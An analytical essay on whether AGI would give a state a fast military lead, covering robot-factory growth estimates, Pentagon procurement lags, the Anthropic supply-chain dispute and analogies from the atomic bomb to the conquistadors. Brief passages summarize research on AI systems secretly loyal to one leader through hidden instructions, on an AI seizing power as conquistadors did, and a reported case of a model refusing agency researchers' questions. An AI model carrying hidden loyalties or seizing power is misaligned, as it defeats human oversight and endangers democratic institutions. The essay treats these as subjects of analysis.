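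In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for physical output doubling every week.

The first stage matters most to a dispute about the next few years, because it needs no robots. An AI could watch through a worker's headset and explain each step, so someone with little training could do some of a skilled machinist's job. This would ease the shortage of tradespeople that Lavelle worries about. But no country has done this on a large scale. A tenfold rise would also require ten times as many machine parts and much more electricity, unless the AI found large savings in both.

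*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for the second stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He removed human labor, added the robots and chips that would replace it, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He found that it could double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays included. His calculation assumes no new technology, so the objection that discoveries take time does not apply to it.

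Binder's method can't show whether the robots would work. Tables like these count a forging line that the Army has paid for as capital, whether or not it can make a shell. The tables also describe an economy that has already automated everything, and Binder expects the early years to be much slower. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

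Some tasks might remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer if people can switch jobs easily, but it is weaker if the remaining task is something like inspecting explosives, which takes years of training.

### Seven doublings in seven years or seven months

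A hundredfold rise takes about seven doublings (2⁷ is 128), which means about seven years at one doubling a year, or seven months at one a month. The argument for abrupt change could hold without an industrial explosion if cheap drones or software were enough, but otherwise it depends on doubling times near the bottom of this table.

| Doubling time | Basis for the figure | Time for a hundredfold rise |
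|---|---|---|
| 8 years | World production of robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 54 years |
| 3 years | American 155 mm shells, 2022–2026 | 20 years |
| 1 year | Calculations by Binder and in *The industrial explosion* | Just under 7 years |
| Under 6 months | American tanks in the Second World War | About 3 years |
| 1 month | No industrial precedent | 7 months |
| 1 week | Analogy with living things | 7 weeks |

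The figures for robotic arms and tanks come from Denain and Rivière, who estimate that American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year once the country mobilized. This shows how fast a frightened government can expand production of one weapon without AI. But the United States did it by turning car factories into tank factories. Production of one product can grow at that rate for a few years by taking steel, machines and workers from other industries. A whole economy has no other industries to draw on, so the tank figure is poor evidence for an industrial explosion.

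The one-year figure rests on calculation alone, since no economy has ever doubled its physical output in a year, but its assumptions can be examined and none is absurd. Monthly doubling is much harder to defend. An economy would have to duplicate its mines, power stations, machine-tool makers and factories within a month. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest large factories ever built, took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Robots could work through the night and assemble prefabricated sections, but concrete still has to harden and parts still have to be shipped. Monthly doubling would probably require a new way of making things, which is why Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest growth in their third stage.

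Some bacteria double in under half an hour, so rapid copying is physically possible. But bacteria make more bacteria, and nobody knows how to get something that grows like that to produce a missile.

In 2026, robots are a long way from copying themselves. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Most humanoids still can't do much useful work. Factories mainly rely on robotic arms, whose numbers doubled every eight years. Binder points out that newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He expects AGI to overcome robots' remaining limits. People have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines, so he thinks robots mostly lack a good enough controller.

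If he is right, robots could become capable very suddenly, through a software update, but production would still have to catch up. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes only enough of some types for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. That would matter a great deal to any one country's arms industry, but it is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

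These estimates leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the first few years best. For a five-year forecast, they are more useful than Binder's annual doubling, which applies only once automation is nearly complete.

### Who gains if factories set the pace

Binder observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Half of everything such an economy had ever made would be less than a year old, so its armed forces would soon have the fourfold advantage too. By Lanchester's square law, an army four times the size of an equally capable enemy would win while losing about 3 percent of its soldiers. Against a rival without nuclear weapons, that could be a decisive military advantage.

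But a state can't spend the same output on both growth and weapons. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. If the other half went to its armed forces, a two-year lead would give it 2.3 times its rival's production instead of four times. The advantage would be smaller still in the slow early years, when electricity generation takes four years to double and a country two years ahead generates only about 40 percent more.

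These comparisons assume both countries start with the same amount of industry, but China has a little under 30 percent of world manufacturing by value and the United States has about 17 percent. If industry doubles every year, China's 1.7 times as much industry is the equivalent of a nine-month head start.

China also builds factories faster. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory can take as little as six to nine months there and usually takes two years or more in the West. Suppose the United States reaches AGI two years before China, and each country starts building robot factories as soon as it has AGI. If American factories take 24 months and Chinese ones take eight, the first American factory opens only eight months before the first Chinese one. China's larger industrial base would more than make up for those eight months. If the American lead were four months, the first Chinese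 factory would open a year before the first American one.

The United States could recover most of this time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. It could also draw on allies such as Japan, a major producer of precision reducers. China is expanding its own production of these parts, and its suppliers and robot makers are in the same industrial districts. Its leading maker of four-legged robots, Unitree, has about 40 percent of the world market, and Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to more than 90 percent below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics.

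Who benefits therefore depends on the doubling time. If doublings took a month, China's larger industrial base would equal a head start of only about three weeks, and whoever started first would win. If they take a year or more, the country with the most factories can start late and still win. Aschenbrenner fears that China could outbuild the United States in power supply for AI, and this concern applies at least as well to weapons. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, partly because such states may have structural advantages in building quickly. Binder thinks that if one country restricts robot factories, others will build them instead. To keep its lead, the United States would have to let companies build robot factories about as fast as China does.

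## Whether a state with AGI could bypass its own military bureaucracy

Even if American companies could build robot factories as fast as Chinese companies, the armed forces would still have to decide to buy the factories' products, find the money and learn to use them. The fifth premise of the abrupt-change argument is that the leading state's institutions do not block these steps. Gradualists doubt this, and the history of Pentagon reform provides plenty of evidence for their view. People who expect abrupt change can reply that a government with AGI might bypass its military bureaucracy instead of reforming it.

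### Why armed forces adopt slowly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, whose two variables are the financial cost of an innovation and the organizational change it requires. The financial cost is lower if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Horowitz expects organizations to change more easily if they spend money on experiments and define their main task broadly. Older organizations find it harder to change because they accumulate people who can block a decision.

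An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favors countries that are already rich, while a cheap one that requires reorganization favors newcomers. Suicide bombing costs very little, but the Basque separatist group ETA, which had long practice with other methods, never adopted it, while many younger groups did. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganize, so few navies copied them.

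The United States is rich and its armed services are old. The theory therefore suggests that the country will be good at buying AI and bad at reorganizing around it. Those who expect abrupt change in effect assume that AGI would make the ability to reorganize matter much less, because AI could do the reorganizing or make it unnecessary.

The American budget process is slow even when everyone agrees on what to buy. If officers decide in spring 2027 that they need a new AI system, the services will already be drafting the budget for the fiscal year that starts in October 2028, so the money will arrive 18 months later at best. Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's amount. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman write in *Move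 Fast and Scale* (2026) that the Pentagon spent nearly five years in total under such resolutions between 2011 and 2023.

A program also needs a formal statement of what the weapon must do. The Pentagon's joint review of these statements often took about two years, until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that process closed in 2025. Once a program has funding, officials still have to sign a contract, test the system and approve it for use. For a device that stops drones, the approvals include permission to connect to military networks and use radio frequencies, as well as weapons safety and legal reviews. These steps add to the time needed for design and production, which helps explain GAO's 11-year average for major programs.

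### What recent attempts achieved

Project Maven is the best evidence that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly. Deputy Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and analysts supporting operations abroad were using its software eight months later. It took about seven years to change how a large unit fights in a way that could affect a campaign. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by the Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years of exercises learning to use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources. The corps believed that about 20 people could then match the targeting work of some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

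Hicks wanted Replicator to show how fast the Pentagon could move under existing law. She announced in August 2023 that it would field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, helped judge whether this was feasible. The first systems reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement. The program cost about $1 billion over two years.

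Hicks and Sherman describe budget and classification delays in the Replicator drone program that had little to do with the drones themselves. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so the team had to look for money that other programs had been slow to spend. The unit running Replicator had no authority to classify information, so another office had to write its secrecy rules. Before the launch, Senate appropriators had objected to letting the Pentagon start new programs freely between budgets, which they thought "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress".

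It is unclear whether Replicator met its goal. A former official said that troops had received hundreds of systems by June 2025 and that thousands more were on contract. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a group under Special Operations Command had taken over the program, partly because of delays. Hicks and Sherman, who want the program to be remembered well, write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the deadline. At best, the Pentagon needed two years and constant attention from its second-highest official to field a few thousand drones, largely from projects already under way. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of about two years could be decisive.

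In 2026, the Pentagon's leaders tried to speed up AI adoption by ordering it. On January 9, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth created seven projects, each with a single accountable leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. He wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any rule that isn't law. The month before, the department had launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

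The department could give people access to AI quickly, but it has found giving the AI access to data much harder. In May 2021 Hicks issued "data decrees" that told every part of the department to make its data visible to the others and usable by them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered them to comply with the same decrees and to hand over catalogs of their data within 30 days. He presumably had to repeat the order because they had not obeyed it the first time.

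President Trump followed on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 120 days to change procurement so that agencies can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, and he gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Those deadlines passed on October 3 and September 3. The memorandum contains no penalty for missing them, and all of it depends on funding from Congress. Orders like these are good evidence of what leaders want, but a delivered drone is much stronger evidence of what the institution can do.

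Hegseth's latest effort is Project Agincourt, which he launched on September 30, 2026, to create an Autonomous Warfare Command that is supposed to make the Pentagon faster. The Pentagon expects setting up the command to take a year, until October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's directors issued a schedule on November 30 under which they will confer with Congress about new powers by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by January 7. A president can create the command himself, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, and the services would probably keep most of the money for buying weapons. If Congress doesn't act,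 the directors plan for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A leader who pushes hard for AI can also reduce the military's access to it. Hegseth's January strategy required that, within 180 days, every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the government but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts.

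The courts split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a federal judge in California had found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under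 FASCSA* (2026) notes that the department had set a deadline of September 30, almost seven months after Hegseth's decision, for ending all Anthropic-related activities. Anthropic was still challenging the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The department could exclude Anthropic and still buy models of similar quality from other companies. If one company were two years ahead of all the others, as is possible under the abrupt-change argument, excluding it would mean giving up the country's lead. The department would then have a strong reason to compromise with the company or use the law to take its technology.

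### AI that does the paperwork

Aschenbrenner expects companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can join an organization like a new employee, without special software built around it. Thousands of these could draft requirements and contracts, connect databases, and prepare the evidence that testers ask for. Much of the delay in procurement comes from this kind of work, so AI would probably save time even under the current rules.

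People would still have to approve the results. Suppose an office receives 20 applications a month and can approve 20. If AI lets programs submit 200, the backlog grows by 180 a month unless the office lets AI do some of the approving. The Pentagon is cautious about that. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to functions critical to security or safety. Developers also may not give nonpublic information to AI tools outside approved department systems.

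These precautions are sensible for an AI that makes mistakes, and officials could relax them for a better one if they had a way to tell that it was better. Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, and Philip Reiner write in a foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government still lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. They add that the Pentagon's early algorithms failed where the data was dirtiest and the stakes were highest. An AI staff would need access to that same data, much of which is classified and scattered across systems that no single official controls.

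Approvals can also get faster without AGI. A Pentagon order described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* requires officials to finish most legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within 10 days and forbids the services to repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Anyone who waits more than 30 days for an answer must notify the defense secretary's office. If this works, some of the lag that gradualists measure was never necessary, and a frightened government could remove it quickly. An AI staff could do little to speed up Congress, which can pass a budget six months late however well officials draft their requests.

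### A crash program or a private laboratory

A government could bypass its military bureaucracy by setting up a separate program with its own money, staff and legal exemptions, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to start a similar program for superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall asks officials to prepare for nationalization and a "Manhattan-scale project" in case AGI threatens the constitutional order. "AI 2027" describes a future in which robot factories in special economic zones avoid the usual bureaucratic procedures.

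Hicks and Sherman describe a more recent crash program. Defense Secretary Robert Gates got tens of thousands of MRAPs, armored trucks designed to survive roadside bombs, to American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among troops in MRAPs were about 75 percent lower than among those in Humvees. The Marine Corps manager of the program attributed its success to steady support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget, and thought most programs would get neither. A president who believed that AGI offered a decisive military advantage might well provide both. But the MRAP also relied on proven technology that companies could already sell, an advantage that a superintelligence's inventions would lack.

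Congress would have to fund a crash program, and it sometimes approves money quickly. Analysts cited by Hicks and Sherman estimate that in July 2025 Congress approved at least $7.7 billion for systems like Replicator's, more than seven times Replicator's original cost. Lawmakers would be harder to persuade if the program had to stay secret from most of them.

A crash program must eventually hand its products to the regular forces, which have to store, maintain and use them, so the adoption problem can return at that point. Troops already knew how to drive a truck, but they would know much less about fighting alongside a machine that no army had used.

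A president could instead ask the company that built the AGI to act on the government's behalf. This would suit hacking best, because the company would already have the model, the chips and the engineers, and nobody would need to manufacture or hand over anything. But intelligence agencies would have to share what they knew about enemy networks. An attack would also need legal authority, which American law gives to military and intelligence agencies, and the company's staff might insist on seeing proof of it.

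The company could also refuse, as Anthropic did. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. Trump tried to limit this power in his June memorandum by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that the military depends on. A contract can probably stop a company from switching off a model it has delivered. Making unwilling researchers build the next one is much harder, although a company whose AI does most of the research might not need them.

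### AI forces and the need for cooperation

AI forces that need no retraining would require almost no organizational capital, the second variable in Horowitz's theory. Robots have no habits to unlearn, and one software update could give every drone the same new tactic. A government could build such a force alongside its existing one and let the existing one shrink.

The old services would resist, as they have before. Gates wrote that he struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that remotely piloted aircraft were part of their future. Hicks and Sherman recount that the Navy set out to build a carrier drone that could attack distant targets but ended up with the MQ-25, an unarmed tanker. They allow that this may have been the wiser choice, but most observers thought the Navy's culture influenced the decision.

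Commanders who wanted a robot force would still have to trust it. Panter and a co-author cite research suggesting there is probably not enough data yet to let an air defense network larger than Israel's Iron Dome operate on its own. Soldiers fighting near autonomous weapons would need to know what the weapons were about to do, or they might come under fire from their own side. A robot fleet in an empty part of the Pacific would require less trust than a robot brigade in a city full of friendly troops.

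Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could let a leader ignore such resistance. Anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the capital and officials to keep the government running. Their ability to refuse has protected democracies. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer has to persuade them. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest when AI systems are loyal to one person, either openly or through a hidden instruction, or when a small group has sole access to the most capable systems.

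The argument is about coups, but a leader who no longer needs officers could also fight a foreign war against his generals' advice. An officer might delay an AI's war plan to protect his career or because he can see that it will fail. Without officers, the leader avoids both kinds of delay but loses the people most likely to notice a bad plan. Bypassing the bureaucracy could therefore help a state act faster without making it more likely to win.

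Timing also limits this route, because a leader can't use AI forces to bypass the objectors until those forces exist. Until then, the objectors help decide what the military buys, tests and deploys, so the first stage of replacing them still happens at roughly the normal pace. The objectors might not realize they were being replaced, especially if each step looked like a sensible way to improve efficiency. Davidson and colleagues worry that a race with a rival would persuade governments to deploy military AI before safeguards were in place. Seizing one's own capital also takes far less force than defeating China, so AI could make a coup possible years before it gave the same leader a decisive military advantage.

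### Whether China would be slowed too

Equal adoption lags cancel out, so the lead that matters in a war is:

lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + rival's adoption lag − leader's adoption lag

The table uses invented lags and gives the United States a two-year lead in the laboratory.

| | American lag | Chinese lag | American lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| China adopts somewhat faster | 7 years | 5 years | None |
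| AI halves both lags | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Only the United States finds a way around | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Only China finds a way around | 7 years | 2 years | China leads by 3 years |

In the third row, bypassing the bureaucracy adds more to the American lead than the laboratories did. If even one of the routes worked well and China could not copy it, the abrupt-change side would have a strong reply to gradualists. But the outcome in the fourth row is just as possible, and it is close to what Horowitz told Schneider he feared.

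China's government has some advantages. Its legislature does not delay the military budget, and no court is likely to overrule its leader in a dispute with an AI company. Cameron Holt, then a senior contracting official in the US Air Force, claimed in 2022 that China was acquiring weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. He was arguing for reform at home, so his figure is better evidence of American anxiety than of China's actual speed.

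China's armed forces have bureaucratic problems too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defense experts and found many of the complaints that Americans make. The experts worried about poor data, unreliable networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust AI at all. China created a Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 to combine its space, cyber and electronic warfare units, then dissolved it in 2024. Corruption investigations have removed many senior officers, including some who ran weapons procurement. Officers who fear being investigated may avoid risky experiments, or adopt whatever Xi Jinping is known to want and hide its failures.

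Xi might have a stronger motive than an American president to replace officers with AI, because he has shown little trust in his generals. But the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and an AI that runs operations faster than party officials can follow would weaken that control. Estimates of how much the two countries' lags differ are guesses, since no equivalent of the GAO publishes audits of Chinese weapons programs.

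## The atomic bomb, electricity, the conquistadors and the Gulf War as analogies

Nobody has seen an army with AGI, so anyone estimating what a lead in AI would be worth, or how long an army would take to use it, has to rely on earlier cases. People who expect abrupt change often cite the atomic bomb, the Spanish conquest of the Americas and the 1991 Gulf War, while those who expect gradual change prefer electricity.

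An analogy supports a forecast only if AI resembles the earlier case in the respects that produced the result. Four of these matter most for military power:

- The source of the advantage. What put one side ahead, and would AI provide the same thing?
- The speed of diffusion. How long did the technology take to spread through the leader's own forces, and how long did it take to reach rivals?
- The size of the gap. How far ahead was the stronger side when it mattered?
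- The opponent's ability to respond. Could the weaker side copy the technology, hide from it or change how it fought?

### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years later, and nobody else had one until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949.

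Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give those who have it complete dominance over those who don't, a situation unseen since the start of the atomic age. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that likening AI to electricity or the printing press understates the danger to national security, and that nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are better guides. They recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day.

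The bomb spread through American forces quickly because it was a finished weapon that an existing type of aircraft could carry. The Army modified some B-29 bombers and trained one special unit to fly them, but did not have to reorganize. Ding and Dafoe (2021) note in *Engines of Power* that fission had only a few military applications, whereas a general-purpose technology has many. The bomb is therefore a reasonable model for Mitre's "wonder weapon", but a poor one for thousands of smaller improvements in logistics, intelligence and maintenance.

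The monopoly also gave the United States much less than complete dominance. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain during the blockade, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and a committee of American officers concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The monopoly may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but it did not let the United States dictate terms.

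Someone who expects abrupt change can reply that a state with superintelligence would not be limited to 50 copies of one weapon, because it could also invent defenses, sensors and factories. That may be true, but it would make AI different from the bomb, so the events of 1945 can't be evidence for it.

The Soviet Union caught up faster than many Americans had expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might need 20 years to build a bomb. It took four, partly because its spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The American lead did not grow afterwards, because owning a bomb does not help physicists design the next one any faster. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. The argument for abrupt change depends on AI speeding up the design of better AI, which it might do.

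The volume by Kreps and colleagues gives several reasons to doubt the comparison with the atomic bomb. Fearon argues that AGI would arrive when the main rivals already have nuclear weapons, whereas Japan in 1945 had no way to retaliate. Kreps thinks AGI would be not only a weapon but also a kind of "cognitive infrastructure" that might help governments predict one another's behavior. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI would be harder to inspect. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs distinctive facilities, which inspectors can look for. Civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

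Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI chips to uranium, because governments can track both and keep them from terrorists. Vaynman and Volpe's objection does not rule out tracking chips, since an inspector might be able to count them. But an inspector who counted 100,000 chips in a data center still would not know whether they were being used to design medicines or missiles.

### Electricity

The gradualists' favorite example is electricity, and it comes from the economist Paul David. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers seemed to do so little for productivity. David (1990) answered that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Twenty years after the invention of a practical light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting.

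Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had to be rebuilt. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts saved very little energy. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which meant replacing the whole system. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

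Ding and Dafoe looked for the same pattern in armed forces. Their evidence includes the dates in this table.

| Use of electricity | First fitted | Widespread | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | Early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet | About 40 years |
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in the German air force | About 20 years |

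Resistance within an organization could also delay adoption. The United States Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. With a radio aboard, a captain who had been master of his ship could receive orders from an office on land.

From this history, Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. They count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and assume that AI follows electricity's timetable. But the same analogy can produce a date that suits either side, because the result depends heavily on which use of electricity one chooses and which year one counts from. Suppose the Pentagon's first major use of deep learning was Project Maven in 2017. AI use would then be widespread by 2031 if it spreads as fast as naval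 radio did, but not until the late 2050s if it spreads as slowly as electric gun firing.

The usual reply is that AI software spreads faster than electrical equipment because copying it doesn't require laying cables or winding copper. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that technology adoption may be accelerating, and cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity than the one before. The Pentagon's launch of GenAI.mil shows how quickly armed forces can distribute software.

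This reply is convincing about access but less so about use. The captains who resisted radio would have resisted it just as much if it had been free, and in the Pentagon, connecting the databases has taken far longer than distributing the models. A better reply is that AI might do some of the reorganizing itself. The history of electricity can't test this, because dynamos couldn't redesign factories. David (1989) warned that his parallel between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

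Electricity spread slowly, but it still gave the leading countries a large advantage that was hard for rivals to erase. Russia jammed Japanese radio in 1904, in the first combat use of electronic warfare, but it had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. In August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. It could not encrypt its messages properly, so the Germans learned its marching orders, and they took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

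Ding and Dafoe compare this with submarines, a narrower technology in which Russia nearly kept up with Britain. They conclude that a general-purpose technology favors countries with a broad industrial base in it, and they reject the view, which they attribute partly to Horowitz, that commercial AI would narrow the gaps between armed forces. They acknowledge that one pair of countries is weak evidence for a general rule. But gradualists who use electricity as an analogy have to accept that a technology that spreads slowly can still leave a rival twenty years behind.

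Ding and Dafoe also collected predictions that electricity would produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Other writers expected electric rays that would revolutionize war. None of these weapons appeared, and electricity's important military uses were mostly in communications. Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity, declared in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. The failed predictions of electric weapons weaken the lesson people draw from Rutherford, that experts wrongly dismiss real weapons, because they show that experts also confidently predict weapons that never arrive.

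### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind "AI 2027", argued in 2020 that a small force can conquer large parts of the world without an overwhelming advantage. In Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the main evidence is three campaigns:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants.
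- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor, took him hostage and ruled through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque set out in 1506 to seize ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and he had taken several of the most important ports by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these conquests. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armored men could still die and gunpowder ran out. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

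His essay is about an AI seizing power, but the argument would also apply to a state that uses AI. Such a state might win with slightly better software and advice, without needing robot factories. If he is right, obstacles in laboratories, factories and procurement offices matter much less than gradualists think.

But the conquerors had a great deal of local help. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala and other cities with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox was killing people on both sides. Pizarro arrived during a plague, just as one Inca ruler was defeating his brother in a civil war.

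After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long histories and withdrew the limit. He has a good reply to the objection about allies, which is that winning them was part of the skill he describes. In addition, Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war, although he too exploited local conflicts.

But diplomacy can only exploit divisions that already exist. The Tlaxcalans already hated the Aztecs when Cortés arrived. A state with superhuman AI would need a similar division inside China or Russia, such as a faction that has its own army and would rather fight its government than a foreign invader. Persuasive AI might widen a split, but nobody has shown that it could start an armed rebellion.

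Kokotajlo's selection of cases is also a problem. He says he is not a historian and that he found Afonso while looking for a third example on the day he wrote the essay. He denies cherry-picking, arguing that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but they did have some. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched inland in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden, the port guarding the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

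Not every conquest was quick. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months, but the Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. His soldiers learned to use captured horses and guns. Within a few years the Incas had become much better at responding to the Spanish, but too late to save most of their empire. A modern rival would start with far more knowledge than the Incas had, since it can read published American AI research and watch how American forces use AI.

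Hendrycks and his co-authors use the conquest differently, writing that if only one country had superintelligence, it could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs." Amadori and colleagues cite that line as an expression of the dominance doctrine. The line suggests that a huge gap made the conquest easy, whereas Kokotajlo finds the conquest remarkable because the gap was modest. The conquest is good evidence that modest advantages are enough only if the gap was modest, in which case it is a poor illustration of overwhelming power.

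### The Gulf War

The lead formula turns months of advantage in AI into years of advantage in technology. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to judge how much those years would matter in battle. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He attributes this outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in equipment such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

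Stephen Biddle, a political scientist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the Gulf War. He counts 240 coalition dead, fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. Even in its quick victory of 1967, Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argues that technology was decisive only in combination with the Iraqis' mistakes and the coalition's skill.

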